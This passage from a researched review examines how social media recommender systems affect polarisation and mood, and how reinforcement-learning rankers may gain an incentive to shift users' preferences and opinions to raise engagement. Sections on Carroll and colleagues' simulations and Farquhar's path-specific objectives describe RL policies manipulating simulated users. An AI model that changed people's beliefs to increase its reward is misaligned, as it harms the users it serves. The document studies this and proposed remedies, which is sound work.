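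A direct test would switch Facebook users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, but nearly all of them already have the algorithm. Meta could run the test on new accounts by starting a random half of them on a chronological feed and introducing the algorithm months later.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts in people's X feeds. Replacing a whole feed would have changed hundreds of things at once. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight traits, including hostility towards the other party, support for political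 violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these traits counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feed was unchanged for the first three. For the remaining week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. The other added hostile posts from the participants' own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

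Oddly, a small increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a very large reduction. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so they saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day in one experiment and 4 more in the other. Each inserted post may have had more effect, but both estimates are also imprecise. The confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from 0.2 to 4.8, so the true effects could easily differ severalfold. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties, but they measured the shifts the day after the study, while the rise has lasted for decades.

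Piccardi and colleagues used short surveys in the feed to ask participants how they felt at that moment, which is more informative than counting emotional words in what people wrote, as the 2012 News Feed test did. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad than their controls, while people who saw more were 5.1 points angrier and 4.4 points sadder. Neither change affected how calm or excited they felt. The results are good evidence that ranking can change mood, because participants reported their own feelings, only their feeds were changed, and 74% said they had noticed no effect from the extension.

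The survey after the experiment did not detect the emotional effects, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. The survey may also have been too coarse to detect a difference of a few points, since it asked people to rate on a five-step scale how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for much longer. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, one also demoted insults and outrage, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations.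 The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The reduction is real but tiny, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it.

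*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a 2026 study on the social network Bluesky, examined people's beliefs about others. For eight weeks, it gave 2,000 US partisans an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted politically extreme users. It argues that ranking by engagement amplifies moralised and emotional posts, which leads people to overestimate how hostile others are. It found no detectable change in how extreme participants' own positions were.

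These studies also recorded engagement, and the results don't consistently show that hostility increases it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, the feeds with less hostility slightly reduced time spent and likes. In the six-month study, the alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment as causal evidence that toxic posts attract more engagement. Its researchers describe it in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

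### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed's effect on people's opinions would be easier to defend if the feed only gave them what they wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed did this in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-based and chronological timelines, shuffled them together, and asked the user about every tweet.

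Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards one political side or the other (0.24) than those in the chronological selection. Readers said that the algorithm's tweets made them angrier (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12), and that the political ones made them feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (0.18).

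This was an audit that left users' feeds unchanged. The figures record how users thought each tweet affected them, and people may be poor judges of that. A reader who says a tweet lowered her opinion of Republicans may have thought just as little of them before reading it, or the effect may have faded a minute later.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The pool held only about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might do better.

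A study of 715 X users found a similar mismatch between the algorithmic feed and people's broader values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Ziv Epstein (not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments), Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in each user's two feeds on the same values. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The likely reason, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, is that users, especially Democrats, reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm seems to learn more from replies than from more common reactions.

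That fits X's published weights, which in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. It also shows how a feed can work against its users without changing them. If a user already argued with every provocation when she joined, the algorithm would detect the habit and show her more provocations, even if her opinions and temper never changed.

### Altered recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics have long argued that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extremes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations taken from YouTube's own. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next one from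 four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. A slanted version of the site suggested three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a balanced version suggested two from each.

The slant changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but it did not substantially change their policy views, hostility to the other party or trust in the media. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing some people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos and others a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout. It didn't find the predicted radicalisation either. The starting video did affect people with moderate views, so the method could detect persuasion.

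Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. The sessions were also too short for people to build up the subscriptions that matter in Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. Liu and colleagues also summarise a longer experiment by Haroon and others, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

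### From an effect to an incentive

Turning on X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the experiment gives no evidence that the algorithm shifted opinions in order to raise engagement. Showing people posts that draw many immediate reactions could have produced both results. The incentive would explain the shift only if people became more engaged because they had become more conservative, and nobody measured whether they did. The conservative lean might equally come from which posts attract replies, or from the company's choices. This explanation doesn't apply to the re-ranking and YouTube experiments, because researchers chose the changes.

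If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, it also complicates the theory. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, a list of followed accounts is part of the platform's record of the user, S, rather than her hidden opinions, θ. A recommender rewarded for later engagement would get more reward by leading users to follow lively accounts, because those accounts bring them back. Any change in users' politics could be a by-product that neither helps nor hurts the platform.

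No field experiment has tested whether changing users' opinions makes them engage more later, which is a premise of Carroll and colleagues' theorem. An experiment on the incentive to manipulate users would have to test this first. Researchers would randomly assign users to a feed that pushes some opinion or an equally engaging feed that doesn't. After two months, they would restore everyone's original list of followed accounts, give both groups the same kind of feed for two more months, and measure engagement. If the first group's opinions had shifted and it now engaged more, that would be evidence that the changed opinions were valuable to the platform.

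The next stage would test whether a ranker learns to increase long-run engagement by changing users' opinions. The researchers would train three rankers on the same data. They would reward the first only for same-day engagement, the second for engagement over the following months, and the third for that same long-run engagement minus the part that the first stage had traced to changed opinions. Each ranker would then serve new, randomly assigned users, whom the researchers would survey periodically about their opinions.

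A long horizon also rewards harmless things, such as keeping users' trust, so comparing the first two rankers wouldn't be enough. The third ranker roughly approximates the policy that the same training would produce if recommendations could not change users' opinions. If the second ranker moved opinions further than the third, and in the direction that increases engagement, it would have changed them because doing so raised later engagement. Each ranker would need several training runs to average out random differences between runs.

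The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, as on X, a simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group. For a shift of 0.03, close to the six-month re-ranking result, it needs about 17,000 in each group, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce both numbers. A large platform could find that many users in an afternoon. Outsiders could attempt a smaller version on Bluesky, where researchers have already run their own ranking algorithms, but they would have far less data to train a ranker on.

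## Designing recommenders without the incentive

The third ranker in that proposed experiment would get no reward for engagement that came from changes in users' opinions. Researchers have worked out several ways to train a recommender like this. The remedies used in live feeds so far are simpler, such as asking users what they think of a video or letting them edit a list of their interests.

### Shortening the horizon

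The easiest remedy is to reward a system only for the user's immediate response. This removes the reward for changing what someone clicks on next month, but as the clickbait example showed, the system can still be rewarded for influence that works immediately. A company can also restore the long-term incentive by accident, through retraining on long-term metrics or through its choice of which models to launch.

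A myopic recommender can also change users' tastes by accident. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction as a long-horizon one, though less strongly. A short horizon also rules out some useful recommendations along with the harmful ones. For example, a system that counts only tonight's viewing has no incentive to recommend the first lesson of a course that gets interesting in the third.

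### Withholding credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon and change what counts as reward. They divide the system's surroundings into *delicate* and *robust* parts. The delicate part is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and might include a person's political beliefs. The robust part is everything else, such as how much bandwidth videos use.

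An ordinary RL system chooses the action with the highest expected reward, whatever route the reward takes. A *path-specific objective* leaves out reward that depends on the system having changed the delicate part. The designer picks a default action ā and estimates how the delicate state Z would develop after it. Training then scores each possible action a as if Z had followed that course:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)],

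where U is the total reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, this keeps the path from an article to a click today and cuts the path that runs through the user's opinions to a click tomorrow.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person had stayed on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because each new decision starts from the person's current position.

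The same rule would only partly protect Bob, the man whom the recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. With his opinions held fixed in the calculation, every conspiracy video counts as −100, so the system doesn't show him any. But if it shows him one by mistake, his opinions change. The next calculation uses his new opinions, under which each further conspiracy video counts as +100, so the system keeps showing them, even though it was never trying to convert him.

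Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people are already exposed to many competing influences, but they see no way to prove this for a given system.

Without stability, users' interests kept drifting in their own experiment. They used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treated users' interests as delicate, and tried three ways of estimating how those interests would develop by default: freezing them at their starting values, simulating random recommendations, and assuming that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step. All three slowed the drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping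 slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. The drift continued under all three estimates because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often.

### What the designer has to know

To use a path-specific objective, a designer needs to know how the user would have developed after the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments can't fully provide this information. Suppose a video leads someone to follow a channel, and the channel gradually changes her opinions. The objective should count the extra clicks that come from following the channel, but not those that come from her new opinions. Measuring this directly would require a user who follows the channel but whose opinions develop as if she didn't. An A/B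 test can't produce such a user, only users who follow the channel and users who don't.

The designer therefore has to simulate users or make further assumptions about cause and effect. Farquhar and colleagues add that someone must also draw the causal diagram and find a way to observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs.

The designer must also decide what belongs in the delicate state, and a mistake can bring back a harm that the long horizon had removed. In the clickbait example, a trusting user is worth 3 points when she sees clickbait and 2 when she sees news. If the designer treats her trust as delicate, the calculation leaves out any loss of trust, and clickbait scores higher at every horizon. The news simulation avoided this problem by treating users' loyalty as robust, on the assumption that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. That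 seems reasonable for trust earned by accurate news but less so for a user who returns out of habit, and the same variable could record both.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues try to learn the missing model of the user from the platform's own logs. The logs record what each person saw and chose, but not what she wanted. A neural network uses her history to estimate her preferences, represented as a list of numbers u. Each item is represented by a similar list x, and the engagement it produces is the dot product x·u, which is higher when the two match. The researchers assume that her probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the items on offer times e^(βx·u), where a larger β means more consistent choices. Training adjusts the estimated preferences until this rule gives a high probability to the choices people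 made.

Designers can then use the model to test a policy before deploying it. In each simulated step, the policy offers some items, the model predicts which one the user picks, and that choice is added to the user's history. The model then updates the user's predicted preferences, and the cycle repeats. Repeating this simulation for many users gives a forecast of how the policy would change their preferences.

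Deciding whether the forecast is worrying requires a standard of comparison. Carroll and colleagues name *safe shifts* that they are willing to trust, rather than trying to define a bad shift, and measure how far a policy departs from them. One is no shift at all, where preferences stay at their initial value (u₀). The other is the *natural preference shift*, the course that preferences would take under random recommendations (uʳⁿᵈ). Ideally, this would describe someone who could see everything on the platform and choose freely. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, since they aren't aimed at any outcome.

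The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

This is the gap between how much the user likes the items she chose and how much she would have liked the same items if her preferences had followed the safe course. If a system has turned a keen cook into a football fan, she enjoys the football videos, but the cook she used to be would not have, so the gap is large. Subtracting a multiple of both distances from engagement and rescaling gives the training objective:

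maximise Σ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ].

The experiments gave the three terms equal weight. Unlike a path-specific objective, this one still rewards engagement from the changed user, so it offsets the incentive without removing it.

The table gives the three terms separately for each policy, added up over a run and averaged across 1,000 runs. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

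| Policy | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL got the most engagement, but with items that users would not have cared for at all under their initial preferences. It moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in another region of preference space. The penalised version kept preferences much closer to both safe courses. It scored highest on the sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximise it. The separate columns show that it got 30% less engagement than ordinary RL and 8% less than the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but Kuaishou has launched systems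 for gains of well under 1%.

These policies trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them using the users' true preferences. A platform could do neither, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise with the learned model. A penalised policy trained entirely inside that model had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17 but still ranked the two correctly, so a company comparing them would have chosen the better one. However, a company that checked a single policy against a fixed threshold might have approved one it should have rejected.

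Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the simulated setting so that the incentive would lead RL to manipulate users. The simulated users choose more consistently when their preferences lie near either of two points, which makes them easier to engage there. They also follow an invented rule, adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. The results show that the method can work if such an incentive exists and the assumed choice rule is roughly right. They don't show how large the incentive is on a real platform, or how much engagement would be lost by applying the penalty there.

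The penalty also applies whether or not a change is good. If a recommender introduces someone to chess and she comes to love it, but she would never have come across it in a random feed, her new interest counts as a departure from both safe courses. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of caution.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what the objective should be if a designer knew exactly how people's preferences change. They compare eight candidate objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

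| Objective | Who scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Rewards winning her approval by any means |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Ignores improvements on that course, and can still reward influence |
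| Constrained real-time reward | The user as she is at that step, with any policy that alters her natural course ruled out | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user as she is now, with later steps left out | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | A version of the user that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, each compared with inaction | Often allows only inaction |

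Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but in Bob's case it strengthens the incentive to influence him. If the system converts him in a single step, the converted Bob scores that step at +100, while an unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at only +10. Influencing him therefore yields more reward than inaction from the first step, rather than from the third as under real-time reward.

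One natural correction is initial reward, which judges the system by the user's preferences as first measured, so the system can't alter the standard it has to meet. Its best-known fault is *reward lock-in*. Suppose the designer first measures Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The best policy by that standard is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he stopped believing them by chance, the system would try to make him believe them again, whatever he now wanted. Measuring his preferences again at intervals may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

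Optimizing initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He would then hate the life and score it at −10 per step, but the objective counts only his original preferences, so the assistant would keep encouraging him.

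Natural shifts reward allows people's preferences to change, but only as they would have changed anyway. It also fails in the clickbait example. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default there, so the system scores content by the preferences of a user who still trusts the site. That user would give clickbait 3 points every time, so the system shows it to the real user, who stopped trusting the site long ago. The penalised objective of 2022 combines this approach with real-time and initial reward, so it has milder forms of all their faults.

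A designer could instead forbid influence outright, as the constrained version of real-time reward does, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves doing nothing as the only policy. A privileged reward function avoids that if the designer picks the right version of the person, which for a political feed means deciding which politics the user ought to have. Even a good choice can go wrong, as it does with the poet, because satisfying the chosen version may mean turning him into someone else.

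Carroll and colleagues' own proposal starts from *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to the version of the person with cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version that the person could become must find the outcome at least as good as inaction. The designer then looks for a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. ParetoUD is the name for the two conditions together.

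In one of the earlier examples, a system could put a person in a mood where she enjoyed everything more, though both before and after the change she would rather it left her alone. A system that maximised real-time reward would favour influencing her, but the unambiguous desirability rule correctly forbids this. The rule allows a tutor whom a student would choose both before and after the lessons.

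In Bob's case, the rule permits no action. Over three steps, his natural self scores inaction at 30 and a run with one conspiracy video at −80. Most people would be content with this outcome for Bob, but the story of Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer, has the same numbers, so the rule forbids her trainer too. Her tired self dislikes the first nudge, and one objection is enough for the rule to forbid it.

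Any other rule based only on scores and transitions would also have to treat Bob and Diana alike. A designer who wants to allow one kind of influence and forbid the other must therefore judge which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They also suggest that if no action passes their test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

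### Asking people what they think

Surveys address a different problem with measuring engagement, which is that people watch things they don't value. Someone who keeps watching a series because of its cliffhangers might answer a survey question about it differently from someone who loves it.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks users, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta uses the answers to train a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs and estimates how a user would rate any video. The system gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low ones. When the older rules for guessing interests identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%.

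Kuaishou asks users a blunter question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which they can answer with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears with about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people who see it respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers in ordinary training. The system therefore learns from the answers in a separate part of the network, which the clicks can't overwrite, and nudges the main ranking towards that part's predictions.

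Engagement rose in both companies' tests. In a test on more than 10 million users, Meta recorded 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In Li and colleagues' seven-day test, time on the app rose by 0.40% in one setting and 0.34% in another, while the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, respectively. However, the companies chose to launch these systems. A survey model that made people happier but led them to spend less time on the app would have been less likely to pass the same tests or appear in a paper.

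Surveys have a more basic limit as a remedy for manipulation. Like a click, an answer about the current video reflects the user's preferences at that moment, even if the system has changed them. A fully converted Bob would say that conspiracy videos match his interests perfectly. In the 2024 paper's terms, this is still real-time reward, though it measures the person's current views better than clicks do. Asking people months later whether they were glad they had watched the videos would catch some regrets, but it would also bring the objective closer to final reward, which gives a system even more reason to change their preferences.

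### Letting people edit their interests

Explicit controls let a user state a preference that her behaviour doesn't reveal, and that may even contradict it. Meta has noted that some Facebook users like a post and then use the Show Less button on it. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) says that people seldom use such controls, and that the controls often have little effect when they do.

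Instagram's Your Algorithm feature is a more serious attempt. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as painting or reality TV. The system checks these against her history and shows her the best-supported ones, and she can add interests or remove them. It stores her edits separately from the interests it inferred and keeps them until she changes them, regardless of her later behavior.

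In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. They rejected 41% of the others because they had watched the content without being interested in it, and another 29% because the interest had been temporary. A system that learns only from viewing would have kept recommending both kinds of content.

The edits also change what users see. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, but in a randomised experiment, switching off the parts of the system that act on additions cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Part of that effect came from reserving places near the top of the feed for the new topics.

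The effect on engagement is mixed. Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each and were more likely to skip within three seconds. These are averages per video, so it's unclear from them whether people who edit their interests spend less time on the app overall. But a ranker rewarded for watch time alone would probably move the requested videos back down the feed.

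CTRL-Rec lets a user type a request in her own words, such as asking for respectful posts that disagree with her. It adds a term to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + w × v(u, i, r),

where v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given the request r. Asking a language model to judge every item would be far too slow, so Carroll and colleagues trained a smaller model on 220,000 of its judgements about films. A new request then needs one quick calculation, and it can affect which items enter the pool as well as their final order. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall. Nineteen people are too few to detect a loss of the size that would worry a platform.

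The weight w determines how much control people really have. Platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests. If they set w that way, users would get about as much control as is good for engagement. Carroll and colleagues mention that a platform could let users set w themselves.

Controls come closer than surveys to protecting a user's earlier preferences from her later ones. If she removes gambling videos from her interests in a calm moment, a late-night binge won't cause the recommender to add them back. This resembles initial reward, but with much less risk of lock-in because she can change her settings whenever she likes. That freedom also means that controls offer little protection once a feed has changed what she wants, since she will then choose her settings according to her new preferences.

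### Ranking for agreement across groups

*Bridging* algorithms favour content that people on opposing sides both value. X uses this principle in Community Notes, which lets users write and rate short corrections to posts. A model subtracts the part of each rating that is due to the rater sharing the note's point of view, and X displays the notes that still score well.

In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, 1,433 people received a bridging feed, which replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. On its own, this feed had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. It significantly reduced time spent on X but made no clear difference to time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

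A ranking that promoted traits such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage, did better, lowering the index of affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's reported experiences. Adding news from credible sources lowered polarisation by about as much, but people liked their feeds less. The five rankings together reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, so Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its own interests and society's.

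Reducing polarisation also influences people. Across the five rankings, participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Many people would call that an improvement, but a committed party member might not. In terms of the eight objectives, the designers have openly favoured a less partisan version of the user.

Organised groups can also exploit a system that rewards agreement. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose past ratings were informative, partly to reduce attackers' influence. The paper acknowledges that someone could still build a reputation by rating honestly and then use it to attack a few targets, and that a coordinated group could shift the consensus used to measure everyone's reputation.

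The re-ranking feeds have one advantage over surveys and clicks. Their classifiers scored posts on their wording, regardless of how the reader responded. Changing the reader could not raise a post's score, so the ranking had no incentive to change anyone. A platform would lose that advantage if it trained a ranker over many months to maximise the approval posts receive from both parties, because the ranker could then raise its score by making the two parties' tastes more alike.

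## Consent, autonomy and the law

A company that stops rewarding its recommender for changing users will probably lose some engagement, so it may not stop unless users or governments press it to. The first big public argument about what platforms owe the people whose feeds they control began in June 2014, when readers of the paper on Facebook's 2012 News Feed experiment learned that the company had not asked the participants for their consent.

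### Whether a data policy amounts to consent

Kramer and colleagues dealt with consent in two sentences. They wrote that software counted the emotional words, so no researcher read anyone's posts. They concluded that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research".

The argument about counting words by machine concerns privacy. It doesn't make it more acceptable that the experiment also hid friends' posts from people to see how they would react. A critic on the medical site KevinMD (2014) compared Facebook's policy with the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, under which informed consent includes a description of the study's purpose, expected duration, risks and benefits. People who opened a Facebook account in 2009 could not have learned any of this about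 an experiment in 2012.

Social Science Space (2014) noted doubts about whether the clause allowing research was in force during the experiment. *Forbes* reported that Facebook added the word "research" to the policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment ended.

The Common Rule covers most federally funded research, and many universities apply it to all their work with human subjects through institutional review boards. Facebook paid for its own experiment, so the rule did not apply. Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". Social Science Space gives a different reason, that the academics received only anonymised data. Both reasons concern who ran the experiment and who handled the data, but the ethical question came from the design of the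 research, which the paper credits to all three authors.

The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern in July 2014. He explained that the journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, under which consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rule when it collected the data, and the rule did not forbid using the data afterwards, so the editors had thought it appropriate to publish. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. Some critics wanted a retraction, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*, but the journal did not retract the paper.

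### Objecting to the test but not to the product

People were outraged mainly because participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and no independent body had properly reviewed the study's ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who became the best-known defender of such research, pointed out that a company can choose a ranking algorithm by guesswork and apply it to everyone, and few people will demand that it ask permission. If the company applies the algorithm to a random half of its users to find out its effects, people accuse it of experimenting on them. Yet the test exposes fewer people to the algorithm and helps establish whether it is harmful.

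Meyer calls this inconsistency the *A/B illusion*. Meyer and colleagues later found evidence for it in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019. People often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either policy being applied to everyone without a test.

The argument works best when both versions are acceptable. If a hospital could reasonably use either of two checklists, a patient seems to lose nothing when the choice between them is random. Facebook's experiment fits this less well, because nobody had proposed a product in which the News Feed hid up to 90% of friends' cheerful posts. Defenders can reply that the ordinary News Feed already left out many posts, by criteria that users did not know and with effects on mood that nobody had measured. That is a good reply, but it justifies examining the product more strictly as much as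 it excuses the test.

Meyer also argued that a review board could have approved the study. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would not be practicable without the waiver. Telling people in advance that Facebook was about to hide their friends' happy posts would probably have changed what they wrote. This is a strong answer to critics who demanded prior consent, but not to those who wanted independent review, since a board can only grant a waiver if someone asks for one. It also doesn't explain why Facebook could not have told participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which would have taken little effort.

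### What Facebook changed

*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the backlash surprised the researchers, Facebook and the journal, and that Facebook and the lead author of the criticised paper both apologised. One of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public.

In October 2014 Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, announced an enhanced review for research on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, or on particular groups, such as people of a certain age. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, all Facebook employees, would review these studies before they began. Schroepfer wrote that Facebook should have considered ways of studying the question without an experiment. The company did not promise to ask users for consent.

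Meyer and others warned that the criticism would drive such research underground. Bit by Bit raises the same worry, that companies may have kept running these experiments but stopped talking about them. Nobody can count unpublished experiments, so the evidence is indirect. Companies kept publishing live tests of recommenders, but the tests from YouTube and Kuaishou measured watch time and return visits, which provoke less anger than moods. Meta let outside academics change feeds during the 2020 election, but only for people who had consented. Its own 2020 study of mood, Project Mercury, became public through a lawsuit. This pattern fits the warning, though a company has other reasons not to publicize a study that found people felt better without its product.

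### Acting on desires one would rather not have

Even if users fully consented to experiments, their ordinary feeds would stay the same. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown argues that feeds trained on behaviour interfere with people's ability to live by their considered aims. Brown starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between two levels of desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. He endorses the second desire on reflection, and on this view he is more truly himself when he acts on it.

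A recommender only has data on what people do. As with the true-crime series, viewing time doesn't show whether someone valued a video. In one of Brown's examples, a person may stop scrolling only because her spouse is talking to her. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate people's considered desires "by design".

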